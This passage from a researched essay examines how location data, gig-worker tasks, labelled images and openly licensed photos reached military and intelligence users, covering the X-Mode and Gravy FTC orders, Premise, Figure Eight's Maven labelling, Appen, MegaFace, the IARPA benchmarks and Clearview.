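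X-Mode had no direct contact with most of the people it tracked. Its contracts required app developers to obtain all necessary consents, and it told Cox that it gave developers consent tools and audited their compliance. But the FTC wrote in its analysis of the settlement, *X-Mode Social, Inc.; Public Comment* (2024), that contract terms "without additional safeguards" do not protect consumers' privacy.

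According to the complaint, X-Mode tracked the wording that apps showed their users and knew that some of it was deficient, but it kept using the data without making developers correct the wording. X-Mode had written some of the deficient wording itself. Its template never mentioned national security uses, so a developer could have followed it exactly and still not have obtained informed consent to them.

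X-Mode's contracts also failed to control what customers did with its data. In at least two known cases, buyers broke their agreements by reselling the data, and X-Mode could not know everyone who had received it. A promise to obtain consent, or not to resell data, is weak evidence of compliance when nobody checks.

### What the order bans, deletes and allows

The FTC made the order final in April 2024. It imposed no fine, but later violations can lead to civil penalties. The order bans X-Mode from selling or using location data tied to sensitive places in the United States, with narrow exceptions. These places include medical facilities, religious organisations, prisons, union offices, schools and shelters. X-Mode must also try to prevent its customers from using its data to find out where people live or link them to protests or LGBTQ+ services.

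For other location data, X-Mode needs a record of consent. The order's standard, "affirmative express consent", resembles the European definition. People must receive an explanation that is separate from any privacy policy, states the purposes, and links to a description of the types of recipient. However, X-Mode may accept a lower standard from its suppliers where this one is not feasible, as long as users specifically agreed to the collection, use and sale of their location data.

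The deletion terms appear in the FTC's *Decision and Order*, the proposed version published in January 2024:

| Material | What X-Mode had to do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Past location data collected without full consent | Delete them within 60 days | It could keep data if it obtained consent within 90 days, or removed what made them identifiable or sensitive |
| Models, algorithms and other products made from those data | Delete them within 90 days | This covered only products in X-Mode's own custody or control |
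| Data already sold | Tell customers from the previous three years that the FTC requires deletion or de-identification | The order did not bind the customers |

The order therefore covered models as well as records, but only those X-Mode held. Contractors that had already copied the data or built something from it were not parties to the settlement.

Under the order, X-Mode may still sell data collected in the United States to a defence contractor if it has a record of consent, leaves out sensitive places and follows the other rules. A much broader exception covers data "collected outside the United States" and used by federal agencies for national security. The order excludes such data from its definition of location data, so the consent and deletion rules for location data do not apply. X-Mode's chief executive said in 2020 that the company tracked 25 million devices a month inside the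 United States and 40 million elsewhere, so the exclusion could apply to about three-fifths of these devices.

Three campaign groups objected to the exclusion in *Comments of EPIC, Demand Progress, and EFF* (2024). They asked where "collection" happens if an American uses a foreign app whose publisher sells the data to a US broker, and warned that brokers could shuffle datasets to exploit the uncertainty. A Muslim Pro user who travelled abroad would lose the order's protection. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) also said that the exclusion left the problem only partly solved. The FTC kept the exclusion in the final order. The three groups' argument is mainly about Americans abroad, although foreign users of apps like Muslim Pro are the most exposed to US military interest.

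### Gravy Analytics and Venntel

In December 2024 the FTC announced a similar settlement with Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, which sold location data to government agencies. Cox had already named Customs and Border Protection and the Internal Revenue Service as Venntel customers. The FTC alleged that the companies unfairly sold sensitive location data and used location data without verifying that people had consented to commercial and government uses. The FTC finalized the order in January 2025.

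Like X-Mode, the companies had to stop selling data about sensitive places, check that their suppliers had obtained users' consent, and delete past data and products made from them, with some exceptions. The list of sensitive places now included military installations. But the ban has an exception for limited national security and law enforcement purposes. Unlike X-Mode's national security exclusion, which depends on where the data were collected, this exception seems to allow some government use of data about sensitive places inside the United States. A user's consent could matter less under the later order if the buyer was a security agency.

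### Buying data without a warrant

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's long-term location history from a phone company. The case involved 127 days of records, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026).

The government holds that *Carpenter* does not apply when an agency buys data on the open market. In that case, police compelled the phone company to hand over records, while a broker sells its data willingly and would sell it to others. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read the ruling as requiring a warrant to buy commercially available data for intelligence. Special Operations Command told Cox that it used Locate X for overseas missions and followed procedures to protect Americans' rights. Axios' *U.S.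 military buys app tracking data from private services* (2020) described the purchases as legal.

Critics reply that a phone's movements reveal just as much whether an agency demands the records or pays for them. McKenna (2023), in *Why US agencies buy personal info and what it means*, observed that US law restricts how the government gathers citizens' information but largely does not address buying it. Critics call this gap the "data broker loophole". The FTC's case strengthens their argument, because if people did not validly agree to the sale, it is harder to justify the purchase by saying they gave up their data voluntarily.

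However, a warrant rule would do little for most Muslim Pro users, because the Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches does not cover searches of foreigners' property abroad. Protecting these users would require limits on what apps and brokers may collect and sell.

In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying certain data that they otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate did not pass it. Reformers have since tried to attach similar limits to the renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies compel US communications companies to hand over foreigners' messages. In June 2026 the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218, according to Axios' *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension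 ahead of Friday deadline* (2026), and the law lapsed the next day. EPIC wants any renewal to close the data broker loophole.

Surveillance under Section 702 continues despite the law's lapse because a court had already approved it for a year. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that the government asked Congress in November to restore the law, and that some senior Democrats supported renewal before the new Congress met. As of 18 November, it was undecided whether renewal would go into the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Purchases from data brokers never depended on Section 702, so the lapse did not affect them. Earlier in the year, the FBI told the Senate that it was still buying location data.

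Disclosure has improved somewhat. In September 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its first report on the intelligence agencies' commercial data. The report included figures on sensitive data and some of the spending. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) called on Congress to require similar disclosure from federal law enforcement.

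### Tracking people and training models

The evidence about X-Mode and Locate X concerns tracking and analysis, and neither Cox's reporting nor the FTC's documents describe a military model trained on the data. The order's deletion clause mentions models, but in a legal definition whose examples are predictions and advertising categories.

Analyzing location data can do harm even if no one trains a model on it. Sierra Nevada Corporation, one of the contractors on X-Mode's old customer list, was behind a report that used phone locations to claim that something disruptive happened at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in October 2019. Cox described the report as widely discredited. EPIC, Demand Progress and EFF also cite a contract between the US Air Force and SafeGraph, another location broker, to improve "targeting cycle and decisions". This links commercial location data closely to the use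 of force, but the quoted purpose does not show that anyone trained a model.

AI can make purchased records more useful even if nobody trains a model on them. Patel (2026) warns in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that commercial language models give the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could use against Americans.

Strava exposed military sites by publishing a world map of its users' combined activity in November 2017, without selling records to a defence buyer. The following January an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, pointed out that the map revealed military bases in countries such as Syria and Afghanistan, where foreign soldiers were among the few people recording their runs. Strava had left out activities that users marked as private, but the remaining routes still showed the layout of some bases. A soldier who willingly shared a run might not have realised what it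 would reveal when combined with other people's, and could not consent on behalf of the others stationed there.

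## Paid contributors who were not told of a military client: Premise, Figure Eight and Appen

Most of the phone owners X-Mode tracked had only installed an app, whereas Premise, Figure Eight and Appen paid people to collect or label data. All three companies also did military work without telling those people who the client was. Paid contributors know that somebody wants the result, but they may be badly wrong about who wants it and why.

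### What Premise paid people to do

Premise Data, a San Francisco company, launched its app in 2013 to record prices in developing countries. Users choose small paid tasks, such as answering a survey, counting cash machines or photographing the outside of a hospital. A task that takes a few minutes may pay five to ten US cents, according to PetaPixel's *Photo App Turns Users Into Unwitting Spies for US Military*.

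Premise struggled to make a profit from its original business, and in 2018 its board hired a new chief executive, Maury Blackman. Former employees told Byron Tau of the Wall Street Journal that Blackman pushed for military and intelligence contracts (*App Taps Unwitting Users Abroad to Gather Open-Source Intelligence*, 2021). Tau found federal spending records showing that Premise had received at least $5 million for military projects since 2017, from the Air Force, the Army and defence contractors. About half of Premise's clients were private businesses, and the app did not tell users which client had ordered a task.

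In 2019 Premise prepared a pitch for a US special operations task force in Afghanistan. It offered to measure how well American information campaigns were working, to map mosques, banks and internet cafes, and to monitor mobile and wifi signals covertly across 100 square kilometres. The tasks would have to "safeguard true intent", which meant that contributors might not know they were working for a government. Premise told Tau that the pitch described only potential capabilities and did not reflect its actual work for military clients. The coalition forces in Afghanistan did not answer when he asked whether they had seen the pitch or hired Premise.

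But Premise made similar offers elsewhere. It proposed "wireless network mapping" in a document for an Air Force grant, which it won. In another document, it described "proxy activities", such as counting bus stops, that would give people a reason to move around while their phones gathered data in the background. People counting bus stops would not know what data they were collecting or for whom, whereas Pokémon Go players at least knew they were filming a statue.

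An army can use the signal strength of nearby phone masts and wifi points to help jam communications, and the names of wifi networks to locate a device even when its GPS is off. Premise's *Privacy Policy* (2024) instead tells contributors that the company collects this data to help its partners "improve network coverage" and to provide a better service.

It is hard to tell whether the military used Premise's data for intelligence, for training models or for both. In 2019 the Air Force paid the company $1.4 million for "persistent ground ISR" (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance). The Air Force Research Laboratory told Tau that the contract was for data science and machine learning work for military units, but gave no details.

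The military work continued after Tau's report. In a 2025 lawsuit, Christopher Vanek, a former executive, listed contracts he said he had won for Premise, including one with US Central Command and one with an information warfare task force. In *Former Ranger Regiment commander sues San Francisco info warfare contractor*, Poulson describes the contracts as worth tens of millions of dollars, but the five with stated values total about $9.9 million. Premise denied all of Vanek's allegations.

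### The Ukrainian fields and the danger to contributors

In 2019 Premise gave users in Ukraine a harmless-looking task, photographing certain fields and farms around Odesa and Kyiv. The Wall Street Journal's *Gig App Gathering Data for US Military, Others Prompts Safety Concerns* (2022) revealed that the photographs were for Descartes Labs, a government contractor whose work was funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Descartes needed them to check how accurately its software identified crops from space.

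Descartes was therefore using the photographs to test a model. Testing does not change a model's parameters, so a promise not to train on contributors' data would not have ruled out this use, even though a developer can use test results to improve the model or persuade a customer to trust it.

One of the fields lay next to a military checkpoint, and armed soldiers chased the contributor away. Premise said it deleted the task as soon as it learned of the checkpoint.

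A contributor in Afghanistan told Tau that the app had offered him several tasks to photograph Shiite mosques in western Kabul, an area that Islamic State had repeatedly attacked. He suspected spying and declined. Premise replied that photographing the outside of religious buildings was a standard task all over the world. No evidence links the mosque tasks to a military client, but the man had to decide whether to take the risk without knowing who wanted the photos.

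Premise told Tau in June 2021 that none of its more than three million contributors had come to harm. That November Premise (2021) disclosed 25 arrests or detentions over the previous few years. The two statements are compatible only if being arrested or detained does not count as harm. The company compared the 25 incidents with its total of 3.5 million contributors, which makes the work look safer than it was. Premise said that 90 per cent of its work consisted of surveys, which people can answer at home, so the risk to those who went out with a camera must have been higher than the comparison suggests.

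Contributors can also be in danger when there is no military client. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, a Ukrainian military leader claimed that Russia was using Premise's app to collect data about targets, NBC Bay Area reported. Premise called the claim false and suspended its tasks in the country. It resumed them on 2 March, saying that a law enforcement body and Google had cleared it. A Ukrainian contributor accused of helping Russia could not have shown who had ordered the photographs, although Premise (2022) wrote that it knew "exactly which customer requested every single task".

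In an August 2023 court declaration, reported by the investigative journalist Jack Poulson, Blackman confirmed that Premise had military and intelligence clients and called their identities a closely guarded trade secret. He warned that revealing them could put workers at risk "simply by virtue of having the Premise app on their phones". That may well be a good reason not to publish a list of clients, but if the risk is serious enough to justify secrecy, people would want to know that Premise has such clients before they install the app.

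### Premise's defence that it disclosed possible sales

Premise's main defence is that contributors accept terms that allow it to share the data with, or sell it to, any private company or government. Premise disclosed more than X-Mode did to users of its own apps, but contributors still learn little from these terms. "Government" could mean a health ministry, as Premise's own examples of government work include overcoming resistance to vaccines, and a contributor in Kabul would have to guess that it also covered American special forces.

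The wording has since become vaguer. Premise's *Terms of Use* (2024) describe the recipients only as clients and those clients' customers, and do not mention armed forces. They let Premise exploit and sublicense contributors' content "for any purpose". They also treat signing up as "positive consent" to the sharing of any personal data in that content, and state that clients may use artificial intelligence to analyse what they receive. Such blanket consent would not be valid under the EDPB's guidelines, because it is bundled with a contract and specifies neither a specific purpose nor the recipients. Premise could easily tell contributors more, since its terms provide for a notice with each task that can explain how the data will be used or shared.

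Contributors may also find conflicting assurances. Premise promises on its *Privacy and Security* web page that it "never shares Contributors' personal data with Customers", but its privacy policy allows it to share the information it collects about contributors, including their photographs and recordings, with clients or sell it to them.

Blackman also argued that the data was not intelligence because it was "available to anyone who has a cellphone". Anyone can photograph a hospital, but Premise told the British government in 2020 that it could supply more than 100 types of metadata from contributors' phones, including their location and installed apps, which a passer-by could not collect. Even if a building is public, the person photographing it may not have agreed to work for an army.

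In 2025 Culmen International, a government contractor, bought Premise's public-sector business, according to Washington Technology's *A handful of acquisitions to note as September starts* (2025). Poulson reported in *Foreign weapons acquirer purchases gig-work polling firm* that Culmen has supplied foreign weapons and ammunition to US Special Operations Command. The licence in Premise's 2024 terms extends to the company's "successors and assigns", so it could pass to a defence contractor without anyone asking the photographers again. It is unclear whether the sale included older photographs.

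### Figure Eight and Project Maven

Figure Eight ran a website where people did small labelling jobs for pay. In October 2017, when the company was still called CrowdFlower, Google sent it overhead images for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video with AI. The Intercept, which obtained internal emails about the work, reported that the software was meant to help Air Force analysts sort through thousands of hours of footage and choose targets. According to leaked documents, officials wanted to be able to select a building on the screen and see the vehicles, people and anything else linked to it.

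The workers marked objects such as buildings and trees in the images. The model learned directly from these labels, which served as the correct answers. Google's engineers refined the instructions over the following month as the first results came in.

Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed the company's role in 2018 and said the workers had not known they were working for Google or the military. "Our customers have the option of showing who they are," he told The Intercept. "Most of the time, it's kept anonymous." A former worker said people usually got a reason for a task, such as helping machines to recognise a product, but not the name of the company that would receive the data. The task revealed little about the client, because Figure Eight sold similar labelling to developers of driverless cars.

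Data protection law gives these workers very little protection. A label that marks a shape as a building contains no information about the person who drew it, so Figure Eight could deliver the labels without sharing any of the workers' personal data. The workers could still object, like the Pokémon Go players van den Hoven spoke for, that they had unknowingly helped build a military system.

Google's employees had a choice that the labellers lacked. When they learned of Maven in 2018, several resigned and others protested, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Pleskow said he knew of no similar discontent at Figure Eight, but this is weak evidence that the workers did not mind, since someone who had labelled thousands of anonymous images could not tell whether any were for Maven.

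The evidence about Maven is unusually good because internal emails show Google sending the images, and a named employee of the labelling company confirmed what the workers did and did not know. It does not cover how the finished software performed or whether anyone used it to select a particular target.

### Appen's language data

Appen, founded in Sydney in 1996, sells text and speech data used to train language software. Its workforce is about a million people, many in poorer countries. In February 2026, Niamh McIntyre, Edwin Okoth and Cam Wilson of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom, published an investigation into Appen's military work. The investigation also appeared as the Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026).

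The reporters examined contracts worth $17 million that US military agencies had awarded to Appen between 2005 and 2020. They interviewed nine former managers, as well as people who had done Somali tasks for the company. They also sent freedom of information requests to several military units, most of which did not reply or found no relevant records. One unit sent 720 fully blacked-out pages. Appen did not respond to requests for comment.

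The contracts link Appen's data to three kinds of military work:

| Military work | What the contracts show | What the reporters could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| "Tactical language interpreter", 2015–2017 | Three subcontracts for language data files, worth $287,500; one mentions the Rivet Joint, a US spy plane | Whether the data helped to process intercepted speech, test a new capability or train the crew |
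| Speech recognition in Somali | The sale of a database of Somali telephone conversations with transcripts | What the military intended to do with it |
| Air Force research on "speech and audio exploitation" | A project to support "military applications" that specifically mentions Somali | Which workers' tasks, if any, contributed to it |

The Rivet Joint work, the story's most striking detail, was worth $145,000, less than one per cent of the total. The reporters found no evidence that either Somali contract was connected to the plane.

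Computers learn a language from examples, and Somali has few ready-to-use ones. A former manager, whom the Bureau calls Will, said that sanctions made it too difficult to pay people in Somalia, so Appen looked for Somali speakers in Kenya. One of them, whom the Bureau calls Ismail, had left Somalia as a child and was living in Kakuma, a refugee camp in north-west Kenya. At various times between 2015 and 2018, he transcribed short recordings, some of them from news reports and public meetings. He and his friends used to ask one another what the work was for, and even the project manager's name was hidden from them.

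Somali workers might have had strong feelings about working for a military client. US forces have fought in Somalia since at least 2007 and have killed between 93 and 170 civilians there, according to Airwars, a monitoring group cited by the Bureau.

Ismail may have contributed to a military dataset, but nobody has shown that he did. The article acknowledges this, although its headline states without qualification that gig workers have been helping the US military. *Done Data Work?* (Kauffman, 2026) goes further, stating that the workers contributed to systems used to surveil places including Palestine and Venezuela. The Bureau reports that Rivet Joint planes have flown near Gaza and Venezuela, but it did not trace any worker's data to those flights.

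The investigation establishes that Appen sold language data to the US military for years and that its workers could not find out whether their own tasks were involved. Managers often knew little more. Will knew that some of his projects were for military agencies and generally thought of them as peaceful. But one made him feel that he was "part of a war somewhere", and he could not get further answers.

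### Why payment does not replace information

Payment is evidence that a contributor was willing to do a task as they understood it. An Afghan who photographs a mosque for 25 cents has accepted that price for what looks like market research. He might want far more to do the same for a foreign army, or refuse at any price. The payment is not evidence that he would have agreed to do the task for a military client, because nobody offered him that choice.

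The *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide for researchers who work with language models, reports a similar argument from research ethics, that crowdworkers are human participants in research and that paying them does not remove the need for ethical approval. It also notes that they often earn less than $2 an hour and have few ways to seek redress.

Financial need can make consent less free as well as less informed. Ismail was living in a refugee camp, and Krystal Kauffman began labelling data in 2015 because she was ill, had bills to pay and had to work from home. For someone in that position, refusing an unexplained task is a bigger sacrifice than giving up a reward in a mobile game.

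Workers rarely control what becomes of the things they make, but labellers often have less chance than others to find out how their work will be used or to raise concerns about it. A steelworker is not asked for consent each time a beam goes into a warship, but usually knows who the employer is, can find out what it sells and has colleagues with whom to raise the matter. A labeller often deals only with a platform, which may forbid any discussion of the work. And while steel is sold to whoever orders it, Google already knew the purpose of the Maven labels when it commissioned them.

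The objection is stronger where a company builds a catalogue of data to sell later, as Appen did. When Ismail typed out a recording, Appen may not yet have known who would buy the transcript, so it could not have named the client. But it had been selling to the US military since 2005 and could have told its workers that armed forces were among its customers.

### Are anonymous clients simply normal?

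Pleskow was right that hiding the client is common practice. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, describes projects that are advertised under nicknames without naming the client, and that often require workers to sign non-disclosure agreements. One of them, "Spoofy Doo", paid Egyptians $50 to record videos that imitated security-camera footage. There can be good reasons for this secrecy. A company may not want its rivals to learn what it is developing, and people may answer a survey differently if they know who commissioned it.

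The custom of withholding clients' names gives workers no particular reason to expect a military client, since most of the same work also serves civilian products. It also protects all clients, including those workers might object to. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes an earlier investigation by the Bureau, which found that gig workers in Africa had helped train AI that the Russian government used to identify protesters. They too did not know what their work was for.

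Client anonymity is also avoidable. Figure Eight let customers decide whether to be identified, and a former worker said that the platform typically named clients running academic studies. Some defence labelling is public from the start. Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Loses to Smaller Startup in Bid for US Intel Work* (2025) reported that Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company, had won a contract worth up to $708 million to label data for the US military and intelligence agencies. Job applicants there can look up who the work is for.

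Without such information, workers must rely on clues. Kauffman labelled satellite and aerial images for a client called GeoHIVE on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. At first she marked tortoises in the Galapagos Islands and enjoyed it. Several years later, one task was to mark border crossings in a desert, with footpaths and lone tyre tracks as examples. She completed a few sets of images, for 25 to 65 cents each, then stopped because she feared the results would help someone catch migrants.

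She then discovered that GeoHIVE belonged to Maxar Intelligence (now Vantor), which had contracts with the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense. Those contracts do not prove that either department ordered the border task. Kauffman, who had studied geology, also recognised a clue that would not have been there if the task had been to mark trees.

She proposes letting workers opt out of projects that build weapons or surveillance systems. Platforms already sort people by details as minor as whether they own an iPhone, so they could easily add a question about this without naming the client. But workers could compare the tasks they are offered and work out which ones are military. This would hardly matter to someone labeling images at home in Michigan, but it could endanger someone taking photographs in Kabul, because other people could also work out that the task is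 military. If a company cannot safely tell people there even that a task is military, it should not send them out to do it.

### Ukrainian apps for reporting drones and troops

Some Ukrainians use apps to report drones or troops to their own military. They know who will receive the reports and what they are for, which Premise and Appen withheld from their contributors. Their help also fits Ukraine's policy of cultivating relationships with people outside the state to improve its intelligence, which the US government's National Intelligence University (2023) describes.

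The wartime app Air Alert warns people of air raids, unlike reporting apps, which send information from civilians to the armed forces. Ukrainian programmers built Air Alert in a single day at the start of the invasion, and it had more than four million users within a month (Stars and Stripes, 2022).

Someone who agrees to report a drone clearly agrees to military use of that report. The agreement might also cover using many such reports to train drone-detection software for the same defenders, since the purpose is much the same. It would be harder to argue that it covers a company's sale of that software to another country's army.

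The risk to the person who sends a report is more pressing. The soldiers at the Ukrainian checkpoint chased off a contributor who, as far as they knew, was only photographing a field. Someone who reports a column of tanks is helping one side to fight. If the other side captures that person and searches their phone, it may treat them as a spy or a combatant. Whether the law of war permits that depends on what the person did, and their consent to use the app does not settle it. A person can understand that a report will go to the army without realising that they might lose their protection as a civilian by sending it.

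## Openly licensed photos and maps: Flickr face datasets and OpenStreetMap

Premise and Appen did not tell contributors which clients were military, but someone who publishes a photograph or map under an open licence has no client to ask about. The licence lets strangers reuse the work, and an army that meets the licence's conditions needs no further permission from the work's maker.

### What a Creative Commons licence permits

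A Creative Commons (CC) licence lets anyone copy and share a work without asking the copyright holder. Most versions combine some of these conditions:

- Attribution: users must credit the creator.
- NonCommercial: users may not exploit the work commercially.
- NoDerivatives: users may not share altered versions.
- ShareAlike: users who share altered versions must do so under the same licence.

In *Creative Commons Biometrics*, Adam Harvey (2022), an artist who tracks face datasets, looked at how people use these licences on the photo-sharing site Flickr. He reports that about two-thirds of some 464 million photos and videos with at least one licence condition barred commercial use.

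None of the licence conditions excludes armed forces. A contractor that trains a product to sell to an army would probably breach a NonCommercial licence, but a military laboratory doing its own research might not. In the United States, a company could also argue that copyright law lets it train on photographs without a licence, and so without meeting the conditions.

As with Niantic's terms, permission from the copyright holder, usually the photographer, does not settle the privacy rights of the people in the picture. Don MacAskill, whose company bought Flickr in 2018, overlooked this when he defended the use of Flickr photographs in a face dataset. According to Make Tech Easier, he said people did not have to opt in because they had "already opted into the Creative Commons license". That is a reasonable reply to a photographer who objects to copying, provided that whoever used the photographs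 followed the license's conditions, but the people photographed had not opted into anything.

### From family albums to MegaFace

In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, released a list of links to about 100 million openly licensed photos and videos. Its partners included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does national security research, and a laboratory of In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture fund. Yahoo shared links instead of copies so that a photo would drop out of the collection if its owner deleted it or made it private.

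The following year, researchers at the University of Washington defeated this safeguard by downloading some of the photographs and redistributing them as MegaFace. The dataset contains 4.75 million faces of about 672,000 people, taken from 3.3 million photographs in 48,383 Flickr accounts, according to *MegaFace*, a page on Harvey's website Exposing.ai. The licences of 69 per cent of the photographs prohibited commercial use.

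The university invited companies and research groups to test their face recognition software on the data, and others also used the faces for training. People who downloaded MegaFace had to agree to use it only for "noncommercial research and educational purposes". The university did little to check who they were. The New York Times asked for access in 2019 and received it within a minute, according to its investigation, *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology*.

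The newspaper found that Northrop Grumman, a US defence contractor, and In-Q-Tel had downloaded the dataset. Exposing.ai also found download requests from IARPA (the US intelligence agencies' research funder), Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group and the Military Technical Academy in Bucharest. A request is evidence of interest, but not of what an organisation did with the photographs or whether it trained anything on them.

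IBM also took a million Flickr photographs for its Diversity in Faces dataset, which it hoped would make face recognition less biased. IBM shared the data with companies and universities directly linked to armed forces, according to The Register's *While Google agonizes over military AI, IBM is happy to pick up* (2019). Another Exposing.ai page, *Munich Security Conference*, connects photographs from MegaFace or IBM's dataset to research linked to China's National University of Defense Technology.

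Some photographers had tried to limit the use of their work. Nick Alt told the New York Times that he had chosen Flickr because he could forbid commercial use, and that he would never have allowed his photos to be used for machine learning. Chris Scheufele, a web developer, did not mind, since he expected people to scrape anything public. When the reporters asked about the people in his pictures, he laughed and said he hadn't talked to his wife about it.

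Chloe Papa's mother posted family pictures in 2005. Papa wished the researchers had asked first, because "generally you ask people to participate in research". Sharing the pictures was different from agreeing on her children's behalf to face recognition research. A 15-year-old in Las Vegas was in the dataset because his uncle had uploaded photographs of a family reunion.

Illinois requires private companies to obtain people's consent before they collect scans of their faces. Lawyers told the New York Times that people from Illinois could claim $1,000 for each use, or $5,000 if it was reckless. The newspaper estimated that MegaFace included between 6,000 and 13,000 people from the state. The University of Washington replied that its use was lawful and that the Illinois law did not cover a public university, but that defence would not help the companies that processed the faces.

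The licences' attribution condition creates a privacy problem because crediting a photographer can help identify the people pictured. Harvey found that MegaFace did not properly credit photographers, while the university said it included identifying numbers to respect the licences. The New York Times used those numbers to trace photographers and, through them, some of the families pictured. Harvey's argument that a face dataset must therefore break either the licence or privacy law goes too far, because a researcher could credit the photographer and also obtain the subject's consent, although nobody did that for MegaFace.

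### The IARPA face benchmarks

IARPA's Janus programme aimed to improve face recognition in difficult conditions, such as poor light or an unusual camera angle. Researchers needed a common set of images for comparing their software. Noblis, a US government contractor, built three versions of the IARPA Janus Benchmark (IJB), and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, distributed them.

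Noblis listed people who appeared in many online videos, then scraped videos from YouTube and images from Google and Yahoo, keeping those with a Creative Commons licence (Noblis, 2017). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk checked the results. Open licensing mattered because it let the images "be freely distributed among the research community" (Whitelam, Taborsky and colleagues, 2017, *IARPA Janus Benchmark-B Face Dataset*).

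The sizes below come from that paper, NIST's official guide to the third version (*IARPA Janus Benchmark C*, 2017), and *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026). The versions overlap, so adding the rows would overstate the total.

| Version | People | Photographs with faces | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 500 | 5,712 | 2,085 |
| IJB-B | 1,845 | About 12,000 | 7,011 |
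| IJB-C | 3,531 | 21,294 | 11,779 |

Exposing.ai's page *IARPA Janus Benchmark C* traces 5,757 of the IJB-C photographs to Flickr. Unlike MegaFace, IJB-C came with a list of everyone's names. The list included Jillian York, a digital rights activist who has opposed this kind of surveillance technology. Noblis took 41 frames of her face from a video of a lecture she gave in 2015, and nobody asked or told her. The Financial Times' *Who's using your face* found several Middle Eastern activists and three board members of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in what appears to be the same dataset. They had not known about it either.

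The military or intelligence purpose was much clearer here than for MegaFace. Whitelam and colleagues designed tests around real tasks, including searches of surveillance video. In one IJB-C test, the software detects every face in a collection of images and searches for each in a gallery of known people. NIST's guide compares this to "the operational workflow performed in practice today".

The benchmarks, like Premise's photographs of Ukrainian fields, were mainly for testing. York could object to testing as much as to training, since both help improve a technology she opposes.

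Ordinary photographs can be useful to intelligence agencies too. The US Office of Naval Research helped fund COCO, a dataset of about 328,000 Flickr images used to train software to recognise everyday objects. Harvey found a slide from a 2016 intelligence research briefing that identified people, cars, trucks, backpacks and knives as relevant objects in COCO. The slide shows that officials saw a use for the images, but it does not name a system trained on them.

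### Withdrawn datasets that researchers still use

The University of Washington stopped distributing MegaFace in June 2020, saying that its competition had ended and the platform was too much work to maintain. NIST stopped distributing all three IARPA benchmarks on 14 March 2023 and gave no reason on its website.

Researchers kept using the benchmarks. *Learning to Attract and Repel* (2026), published three and a half years after NIST's decision, reports results on IJB-B and IJB-C and describes them as widely used. The 2026 survey still lists MegaFace as publicly available, but this description may be outdated.

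The evidence is better for datasets derived from MegaFace. In 2018 researchers used MegaFace to make TinyFace, a collection of small, blurry faces like those in security-camera footage. In *FaceMoE*, Narayan and Patel (2026) trained a face recognition model on about four million images from another source, then adjusted it with 7,804 images from TinyFace. The model ranked the right person first in 76 per cent of searches on TinyFace's test images. IARPA paid for part of the research.

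A family photograph uploaded to Flickr more than a decade ago may therefore have helped to train a model in 2026, in work partly funded by US intelligence. The photograph's influence would be small, and more training on TinyFace does not always help. When Narayan and Patel gave a more conventional model the same extra training, its score fell from 72.7 to 71.3 per cent. They do not report that any agency uses their model.

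Datasets often stay in use after their original host withdraws them, because existing copies remain. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites a study by Peng and colleagues, which found that researchers used three other large image datasets hundreds of times in published papers in the months after their creators retracted them. Copies also remained on file-sharing sites. CC licences make such copying easier, because a photographer who changes a picture's licence cannot cancel the permission that earlier users already have.

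### Clearview AI and its European fines

Clearview AI, a US company, copied billions of photographs from websites and social networks without relying on open licences, and built a search engine for faces. A customer uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the software returns similar faces with links to the pages where they appeared. Hoan Ton-That, then the company's chief executive, also requested the MegaFace dataset, according to Exposing.ai.

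In March 2022 Reuters reported that Ukraine's defence ministry had started using Clearview's search engine, which the company had offered for free. Ton-That suggested using it to identify Russian attackers and the dead. He said the company had more than two billion photographs from VKontakte, a Russian social network. The ministry was using the records directly for surveillance, since each search compared a new face with the stored ones, and it did not need to train a model.

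In 2022, regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million over its collection of faces. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was obeying the first decision, and the Netherlands fined the company €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and denied that the GDPR applied to it.

Clearview appears not to have paid any of these fines. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers and said that regulators had found no way to enforce their decisions. A British fine of £7.5 million was also unresolved. A tribunal cancelled it in 2023, but a higher tribunal overturned that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back.

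European regulators fined Clearview for using people's personal data, including data about their faces, without a valid legal ground. A Creative Commons licence for every photograph would not have solved this problem, because a photographer's permission does not provide that legal ground.

### OpenStreetMap's licence and the rule against excluding uses

OpenStreetMap (OSM) is a free map of the world that volunteers draw from satellite images, GPS tracks and local knowledge. Since 2012 its data have been under the Open Database License, which lets anyone use them for any purpose if they credit the project. Anyone who publishes an altered version of the database must share it under the same licence, but an army that combines OSM with secret maps for its own use does not have to publish the result.

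OpenStreetMap is unusually direct with contributors about how their data may be used. Its contributor terms state that the rights they grant include commercial use and do not exclude any "field of endeavour". The phrase comes from the free software movement. The Debian Free Software Guidelines, which define what the Debian project accepts as free software, forbid licences that discriminate against groups of people or fields of endeavour. The Open Definition applies a similar rule to data.

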